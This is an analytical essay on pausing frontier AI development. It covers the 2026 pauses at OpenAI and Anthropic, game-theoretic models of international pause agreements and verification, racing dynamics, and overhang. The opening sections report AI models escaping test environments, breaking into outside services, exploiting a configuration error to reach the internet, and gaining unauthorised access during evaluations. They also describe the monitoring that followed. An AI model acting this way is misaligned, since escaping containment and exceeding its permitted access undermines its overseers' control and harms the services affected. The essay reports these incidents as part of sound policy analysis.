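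OpenAI's summer pause followed an accident in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

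OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold, and Fortune adds that work on customer products also continued. But the changes had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting for more secure systems. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

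The September pause was shorter but seems to have covered more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

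Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze its training environments because its staff were producing them faster than they could check them, and it found problems in over 10% of those in use. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. In summer it paused the riskier environments as well, after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. That pause was smaller than OpenAI's, according to the outside commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. Moving staff in spring may have delayed Anthropic more than the summer pause did, though it published no estimate.

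### Did the pauses change who was ahead?

The top-ranked AI developer was already changing before any developer paused. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into one index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly led the index in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. An Anthropic model overtook GPT-5.2 in February, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In early July, Anthropic held the top five places on a different ranking, based on users' votes, with Google next and OpenAI close behind. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026), which reported those votes, warned that the differences among the top ten were too small for casual users to notice.

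Rivals released new models within weeks of OpenAI's second pause. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Both companies had probably begun work on these models before the pause, so the releases show little about what OpenAI lost by stopping.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, which OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that it scored 59, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. About two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released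 Gemini 4 Neon the next day, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the order may have changed again before December.

OpenAI was not first in the autumn, but it hadn't been first on the users' ranking in July either, and it was only two points behind when Google took the lead. Anthropic, which had paused some of its own training, was first by mid-November. There is no evidence in these rankings that either company lost its place among the leaders by pausing.

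The rankings could hardly have shown an effect from OpenAI's two pauses, which totaled 25 days. Even if all its research had stopped for that long, a milestone 18 months away would be delayed by only about nine days under Gan's formula. A company can gain or lose nine days by testing a new model for slightly less or more time before release. Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in its index during the year. The rankings cover only models that companies have released or given to outside testers, so a delay inside OpenAI might not appear until a later generation of models.

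There was also no rival that clearly continued at full speed for comparison. Anthropic slowed some of its training that same summer, and Google's rise in October could have had many causes. A useful test would need one leading company to stop most of its research for several months while others with similar resources continued, and no company did that in 2026.

The pauses also differed from a planned slowdown because security failures forced them. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He suggests that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks without slowing OpenAI overall. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many a slower OpenAI would have prevented.

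The precautions that remained after the pauses may set a developer back more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing puts a company at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals don't do the same.

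## How long can a pause by all leading developers hold while computing power grows?

If rivals agreed to slow down together, none of them would be at this disadvantage. But each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement, and that trust becomes harder to maintain as they gain computing power. The more chips a follower has when it secretly resumes, the sooner it reaches the level at which the leader paused, and the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

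Gan calls this time the response window. In his usual case, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause. If it waits a year, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating is therefore fast enough at first, but a country that started cheating after a year would already be ahead when inspectors found out.

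### The agreement game

Gan uses a simple game to examine whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter each other from cheating. Each government either pauses or advances. Surviving is worth 1 to a government, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each government's payoffs are then as follows.

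- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- The government that kept waiting gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Both governments prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring helps because a government that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme, leaving the rival with only 1.0, the value of a race. The threat to restart is believable because staying paused while the rival advances yields only 0.6, which is worse than racing.

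Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The programme stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

If the window halves, the governments need twice as much monitoring. Gan assumes that an amount m of monitoring reduces each government's payoff by 27 × m. A joint pause gives each government a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5. The agreement therefore works only while the window is at least 6.89 months long.

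| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each government of enough monitoring | Most each will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. Even before then, the game has a second stable outcome in which both race, so monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

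"Enough monitoring" is also a low standard. At the start of the pause, it gives only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to make cheating a loss on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Enough monitoring to cut that chance to 10% would cost each government about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

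### Which assumptions set the date?

The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the date when the agreement fails depends on values Gan chose for illustration. He says the values he put on survival and control are not based on evidence. The table shows how changing one assumption moves the date.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
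| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after cheating comes to light | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The takeoff is half as fast | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never works |
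| The countries are equal in capability and computing power, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the range the game covers ends at month 31.8. A country that cheated after that would not catch up before Gan's 36-month pause ended.

Shared safety research helps a joint pause hold by making it more valuable. In Gan's simulation, this research cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the game's 10% risk, which raises the value of pausing to 2.6. Each government then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

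In Gan's main scenario, the takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field lasts 18 months. Doubling that to 36 months hardly changes the date, because he adjusts the follower so that it is still six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up.

Rivals that are more alike have much less time. A follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, so the window is too short from the first day. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead immediately, and whether an agreement works depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement works at Gan's baseline cost. A pause that lets followers catch up, such as one with a ceiling, therefore becomes harder to maintain as they do.

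Another important assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's model, the leader still finishes the takeoff first even if it waits out the full 36 months, so the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating if all that matters is who finishes first. The shrinking window is dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack.

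The other is how dangerous a race would be. The game sets this risk at 40%, much lower than the 80% in Gan's takeoff scenario. When he uses the scenario's risks instead, a government that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters its rival from cheating. Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race less deadly, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. But if a full-speed takeoff has only a 25% risk, the governments gain too little from pausing, and the agreement fails almost at once.

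Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration and a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. The game also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make an agreement harder. It leaves out repeated renewals, which might make an agreement easier because each side would have future cooperation to lose.

### Plan A and its stock of chips

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for an agreement of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict it. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement between the United States and China. Between the 2029 agreement and the full pause from 2035 to 2040, developers make progress mainly by adding computing power, because governments can watch and guard chips more easily than ideas.

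Computing power would grow more slowly during this pause than in Gan's scenario. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes the plan's figures, which amount to roughly fivefold growth a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan assumes fourfold growth a year. His agreement fails once computing power has grown about ninefold, which would take nearly five years at the middle of Plan A's range for 2034 to 2040 and about three years at the top. By this rough measure, a five-year pause might just hold.

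But Plan A would also make the two countries more alike. Forethought reports that the United States' share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the agreement to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Developers would also have to publish their methods, which would remove much of China's disadvantage in that area. Between equals, Gan's agreement fails after computing power grows only fourfold, if a 12-month lead is decisive. At the middle of Plan A's range, that growth takes about three years, so the governments would need cheaper monitoring or a larger gain from cooperation for the agreement to last until 2040.

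*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed. It says this could easily leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. Another co-author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

Forethought calculates how fast such a race could be if the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff driven by better software five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would once have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Gan's weaker link between computing power and research speed, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and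 four days in 2040. Either way, an agreement that relied on months of warning would fail. Regulators would also have banned the use of some published methods, and a country that cheated could start using all of them at once.

The plan would make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own centres as it withdrew, so that its rival could not seize them. Both would fall back on smaller "cold storage" stocks, in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement.

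Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this. Fear of retaliation, which prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence, could here stop the wronged country from enforcing the agreement, because it would lose its own data centres too. The country that cheated might already have copied its best models elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. This objection is strong because the plan works only if future leaders accept that loss within days, on evidence that their rival will probably dispute.

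### What would inspectors have to find?

As Gan describes the plan, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train new systems only in audited clusters. The remaining danger is a project that uses undeclared chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* suggests that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the agreement.

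Accounting for a fixed percentage of the world's chips becomes a weaker standard as the world builds more of them. Suppose a secret project becomes dangerous when it has 1% of the computing power that existed in 2030. Inspectors would have to account for 99% of all chips in 2030, and 99.99% once total computing power had grown a hundredfold.

Publishing research also makes their task harder. The same author estimates that 38% of progress in capability would leak to secret projects in a usable form under the plan's most open rules, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. The most open rules would also let outside researchers see almost everything they needed to judge whether the official projects were safe. The author estimates an overall chance of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the official ones or is on course to do so.

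Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a violation and how to respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures, though it covers tracking chips and mutual destruction in detail. This gap matters because every week of argument shortens the response window. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

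### Could monitoring or chip limits stop the clock?

An agreement could outlast Gan's dates if monitoring became cheaper as fast as the window shrank. In his example, a 17% fall in the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 24. For a longer pause, the cost would need to fall by about half within three years, and then by nearly half each year after that.

Some savings on verification look achievable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and checking a random sample, which costs much less than checking everything. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research now could reduce the cost of verification and the security worries it raises. But sampling works only in data centres that inspectors know about. Finding hidden ones depends more on customs records, intelligence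 and informants, and there is no obvious reason for the cost of these to halve every year.

Governments could also stop computing power from growing, and in Gan's model the response window would then stop shrinking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats controls on specialised chips as a possible basis for a moratorium that might have to last decades. Better methods could still shorten the window, since researchers can develop some of them in secret without many chips. A small hidden stock of chips would also matter more if nobody could legally build a large one.

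### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate about pauses, worried that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. A government could write such a ban into law, keep extending a temporary one, or set safety rules so strict that no developer could meet them. He thought a temporary ban would naturally be extended because he saw no way to prove a new AI system safe, especially one that might hide its intentions.

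Overhang is part of his argument. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in capability people expect when it ends, and the more reluctant a government will be to end it. The government might extend the ban again or lift it very slowly, which could prevent the sudden jump it fears.

Barnett also thought a long ban would be extremely hard to enforce. A country that broke it could become very rich, much as tax havens profit when other countries keep their taxes high. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might keep prices above their old level for only a decade. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He may be too pessimistic about chip controls, since he assumes the industry would keep improving despite the ban.

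*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by contrast, predicts that a complete and permanent pause would fall apart within years or decades, with a growing risk of secret projects in the meantime. Both predictions could come true if some countries kept their bans while another left the agreement. That country could then gain a long lead, because its rivals would have to repeal their own laws before they could use their chips to catch up.

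## Is a later and closer race more dangerous than an earlier one with a clear leader?

Suppose company A finds that its newest system hides mistakes from its engineers, and that fixing the fault will take four months. If company B is six months behind, A can fix the system and still be first. If B is three weeks behind, A has to release the faulty system or let B go first, perhaps with the same fault. A pause that postpones this choice by several years but shrinks A's lead could therefore make a disaster more likely.

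### Why a smaller lead can mean fewer precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

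Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore won't try to overtake as long as

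s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from trying to overtake it. If the two are complete enemies (enmity e = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk. If e is only 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows full safety, while a lead of 0.1 leaves an 80% risk.

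To apply this to a pause, suppose that full precautions take six months and that A and B are complete enemies. With a six-month lead, A can take all the precautions. In the earlier example, a 36-month joint pause cut that lead to 1.9 months. If the precautions depend on people and still take six months, A can now take only about a third of them, and the risk rises from zero to 68%. But if computing power speeds up safety work as much as other research, the precautions also take 1.9 months, so A can still take them all and the risk stays at zero.

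A also loses little if both companies prepare during the pause. If they complete four months' worth of the precautions before they restart, neither can gain time by skipping those, and A's remaining lead covers nearly all the rest. The model is therefore a strong argument against a pause only if much of the safety work must wait until the pause ends and then takes a fixed amount of time.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

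Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the teams are complete enemies.

| μ | Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
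|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When all capabilities are known, the risk rises because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ ÷ (n + 1) for n teams, so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. A newcomer far behind the runner-up makes no difference. The small teams that worried McAleese would therefore add to this danger only if they came close to the front.

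The table has an exception at μ = 10, where five teams that know only their own capability are safer than two. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to drop precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a level of precaution that suits its average position. Real AI companies probably know only part of what their rivals can do, because they can test each other's released systems but not the ones still in-house.

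Hiding capabilities might make an unavoidable race somewhat safer, but it is not a good remedy because it also makes a race harder to avoid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose progress becomes visible only after a delay. A longer delay makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

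Adding developers can increase the danger even if none of them is hostile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one wrongly releases it is 41%. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects don't have the means to build a dangerous system, but some could gain them during a long pause if costs fell.

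### Could close rivals keep each other in check?

In the racing model, any AI that works as intended is a success, whoever controls it. But if A's lead gives it four months to repair its system, A also has four months in which nobody else has a comparable system. A company or government could use that time to seize power, and the better its safety work, the more reliably its system would help. Until now, anyone trying to take over a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse, but obedient AI systems could replace them.

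Several developers with similar systems could expose such an attempt or defend others against it. Kokotajlo makes this kind of objection to an AI monopoly, and Plan A partly rests on it. It is a good reason not to treat a clear leader as the safe option. Suppose a clear leader has a 10% risk of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 30% risk of abusing its power. The chance that things go well is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. A close race with a 30% risk of disaster and a 10% risk of abuse has the same chance. Nobody has good estimates of these risks, so we can't tell from this argument which is better.

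How well rivals can check each other depends on how the pause brought them together. A long ceiling on capability may leave none of them with an obvious advantage. After a joint stop, however, A still has the better systems, so B's arrival soon afterwards would limit A only if A needed more than a few weeks to do something irreversible.

A pause could also concentrate power in whoever enforces it. Nora Belrose made this objection in the 2023 debate. She doubted that a global pause was achievable, but estimated a roughly 30–40% chance of tyranny if one succeeded. She put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure to control AI at only 1–2%. On those estimates, a successful global pause would add far more risk than it removed, even if it prevented every such failure. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI is at least as likely as tyranny will reach a different conclusion.

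Armstrong and colleagues' remedies have a related difficulty. They suggest encouraging teams to merge so that fewer compete, but this would also leave fewer rivals to restrain the winner. They also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, but a team may have good reason to fear a rival's victory. Enforceable limits on what any winner could do with its AI would make losing less frightening, which in the model also makes the race safer.

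### Does a burst of progress leave too little time to learn?

Belrose also objected that development would move too fast after a pause. She thought safety researchers learned most by experimenting on advanced systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general AI to study, and she considered much of their theoretical work from that time a failure. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and she expected the fast progress afterwards to leave less time for experiments on the most important systems. Critics replied that the failure of earlier theories doesn't prove the newer experiments are any better. For instance, training a system to behave politely may not change what it is trying to achieve.

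Nick Bostrom raised a similar concern in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence. He listed overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, and worried that people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. They would still have the pre-pause systems, but might get very little experience with systems between those and the dangerous ones.

The 2024 post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* accepts, for the sake of argument, that researchers learn more from stronger systems, but argues that this objection mistakes a side effect of a pause for its main effect, which is to add time. This is especially so if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. The burst of progress afterwards would take some time away, but it would have to be very fast to take away more than the pause added. The author doubts it would be, since a pause would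 reduce investment in chips, research and staff together, and a shortage of any one of them could slow the restart.

A reader replied that a three-year pause could make the largest training run effectively 32,000 times as large. He multiplied a 64-fold gain from cheaper chips by a 64-fold gain from better methods and an eightfold rise in spending. His figure for chips is much too high, since Epoch AI's recent data imply a gain of about 3.3-fold over three years. With that figure and the same rise in spending, the total would be about 700 if methods improve threefold a year, and 26,000, which is close to his, if they improve tenfold a year.

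Another reader agreed with the author about a complete halt to AI research, but thought that limiting only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. He also expected newcomers to learn what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already know, and then race them when the limit ended.

Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario gives a rough estimate of how many months researchers lose, which we can't infer from a large jump in training compute. A 12-month pause at the start shortens the takeoff itself from 18 months to 11.2. Researchers lose about six months with systems in the lower half of the capability range and 0.8 months with those in the upper half, but they gain 12 months with the first system.

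If a month with any system in the lower half is equally useful, the pause gives researchers a net six months with those systems and takes away 0.8 months with systems in the upper half. The speed objection then holds only if a month with the stronger systems is more useful than about seven and a half months with the weaker ones. That is possible, particularly if the most dangerous behaviour doesn't appear until late. But opponents of a pause need to defend a ratio of that size, not just say that researchers learn more from better systems.

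### When faster progress is safer

Gan also calculates what the same pause does if safety researchers learn nothing. He uses the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 75%, and divides the danger equally between two sources. One is the danger from each month that a system of a given capability is in use. The other is the danger from each advance to a stronger system, which Gan assumes doesn't depend on how quickly developers make the advance.

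He adds up these dangers over time into a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk corresponds to H = 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start changes the total by

0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173.

The first number is the danger of using the initial system for another year. It is small because that system is not very dangerous; a year with it adds about as much risk as a day and a half with the final system. The second number is the danger avoided after the pause, when developers have more computing power and spend less time with each of the later systems. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%, because of the burst of progress that worries Belrose. If developers instead resumed at their old pace, Gan's formula would give a risk of nearly 76%.

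A later pause keeps a more dangerous system in use while everyone waits. A pause that starts in month 12.8 does not change the overall risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. If every system in the scenario were equally dangerous, even an early pause would raise the risk, because the takeoff would still end about five months later than it would without the pause.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies a more general version of this reasoning to technology as a whole. Faster development reduces the time spent at each level of technology and can make a society rich enough to spend more on safety sooner. The 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, provided some dangerous technology already exists.

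The blog essay *Strategy* (2026) quotes an important exception to their result. Faster growth makes the transition to new technology riskier if the danger of experimenting rises more than proportionally with its speed. Suppose developers advance twice as fast, so the transition takes half as long. If the monthly danger doubles, the total danger stays the same, but if the monthly danger quadruples, the total doubles.

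Gan's result can reverse if danger rises steeply enough with speed. Suppose the monthly danger of advancing rises with the square of speed, while everything else in his scenario, including the 75% risk without a pause, stays the same. The early pause then raises the risk to about 78%. The pause stops being beneficial if the danger rises faster than about the 1.6th power of speed. The 78% and 1.6 figures extend Gan's scenario and are not his own results.

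Danger might well rise that steeply if people have to check each new system. Suppose evaluators can check two systems a month. If developers go from finishing four a month to finishing six, the pace rises by half, but the number of unchecked systems doubles from two to four. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments in April 2026 was a similar problem. However, no one has measured how the risk of catastrophe depends on speed.

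The 4.7-point benefit is an illustration that assumes a 75% starting risk, and it shrinks if that risk is lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. Scaling his scenario to a 25% risk reduces the benefit to about 2.7 points, and scaling it to 10% reduces it to about 1.2. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, Gan finds a benefit of 2.3 points at the original 75% risk.

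His calculation also covers only one laboratory, so it leaves out the effect of closer rivals. The early pause removes about an eighth of the total danger, but that benefit would disappear if closer competition made every system and every advance 14% more dangerous. Such an increase is easy to imagine, because in the earlier example a 12-month pause cut a six-month lag to 4.6 months, which leaves the leader almost a quarter less time for precautions. So if nobody learns anything useful during a pause, it is hard to say whether even an early one helps.

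### What each side assumes about safety research

The results are very different if safety researchers do learn something. In the table, Gan's 12-month pause starts from the same 75% risk. "Old pace" means developers use only enough of their new computing power to progress as fast as they would have before. In the rows with useful research, the computing power normally used to improve systems goes to safety during the pause.

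| Safety research during the pause | Restart | Month the pause begins | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | Fast | 0 | 70% |
| Achieves nothing | Old pace | 0 | 76% |
| Achieves nothing | Fast | 15 | 83% |
| Works at the scenario's rate | Old pace | 0 | 15% |
| Becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, but half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then | Old pace | 0 | 30% |
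| The same | Old pace | 9.2 | 27% |

Supporters of a pause shouldn't treat the 15% as evidence. At the scenario's rate, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that stricter safety rules, which he represents as a year's pause, would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The large benefit therefore comes mainly from assuming that the research works.

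But the research doesn't have to work nearly that well. At a quarter of the scenario's rate, a well-timed 12-month pause with a fast restart still lowers the risk by about 21 points. Supporters mainly need to assume that what researchers learn from today's systems will apply to much stronger ones. They also need companies to do the research. If companies use the freed computing power to serve customers instead, a 12-month pause that starts in month 10 lowers the risk by only 12 points, even at the scenario's full rate.

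The last two rows partly test Belrose's view. Even when stronger systems make research more productive and early findings lose half their value, waiting until month 9.2 is only slightly better than pausing immediately. For a pause to do harm, research on weaker systems has to be close to useless, and closer competition or faster progress has to add enough danger to outweigh the time saved with dangerous systems. Belrose's account of the years before GPT-3 is some evidence for the first condition, but it is weaker evidence now because researchers in a pause today would have far more capable systems to study.

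A government would also have to act before it had much evidence of danger. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, so the early pause, which helps even if researchers learn nothing, would have to begin while the systems in use still seemed fairly safe. If the government waited for an alarming accident, it might start the pause so late that the pause would increase the risk unless the research succeeded.

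## How can a slowdown be designed to leave less overhang?

A government that acts before the danger is obvious may have to keep its restriction in place for years. How much overhang builds up in that time depends on the kind of rule it chooses. The government needs to consider what keeps improving under the rule, which developers catch up, how the rule ends and what its drawbacks are.

### Ceilings on training compute

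The simplest rule forbids training runs above a fixed size until a set date. As calculated earlier, a developer's first run after a three-year ceiling could be about 16 times the permitted size. Meanwhile, developers that were behind get close to the ceiling, and when it expires they can all start larger runs.

A ceiling of this kind also weakens while it is in force. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that new algorithms could greatly reduce the computing power needed to train an advanced model. Developers can also give a finished model more computing power each time someone uses it, which the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says could undermine rules based on training compute. Both workarounds reduce the overhang, because developers use some of their gains straight away, but the ceiling then slows progress less than the government intended.

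In AI Impacts' essay, Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that rises gradually instead of one that expires. The overhang then depends on how much faster the stock of chips grows than the ceiling. If the ceiling doubles every year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, after three years developers have enough chips for runs about twice the permitted size, compared with 16 times under the fixed ceiling. If a court struck down the rule at that point, runs could jump in size by much less. But the delay is shorter, because the largest legal run is by then eight times as big as at the start. Followers can also still catch up if their training runs grow faster than the ceiling.

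felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, gives two more reasons to keep the overhang small. As it grows, the ceiling becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers are able to break it, and each of them has more to gain by doing so. The essay also argues that a six-month pause may only move the dangerous period to a later date. A ceiling that rises slowly throughout that period makes it longer, which gives people more time to prepare when preparation is most useful.

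The rule could also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only when they meet safety thresholds. Developers would probably meet the thresholds at different times, so they might not all restart together. The paper warns that companies may break antitrust law by agreeing with each other to pause.

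### Limits on chips and on research

A government could limit the chips themselves, by restricting production or capping how many a company may install, so that little unused computing power builds up. Unless companies had been allowed to store chips, development would also speed up fairly gradually after the limit ended, because they would have to buy and install new ones before they could train larger systems. Each developer would keep the chips it already had, so the leader would keep its advantage in computing power.

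Better methods would keep making those chips more useful. Developers could apply most new methods immediately, so progress would continue more slowly and leave little overhang.

The main drawback of chip limits is that they affect everyone who uses AI. felipecalerof rejects limits on chip factories because the collateral damage would be overwhelming, and also opposes a ban on new data centres, which would hold back harmless and useful systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

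In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI calls for governments to have an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development altogether. This would be followed at some point by a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field had justified confidence that it could continue without a catastrophe.

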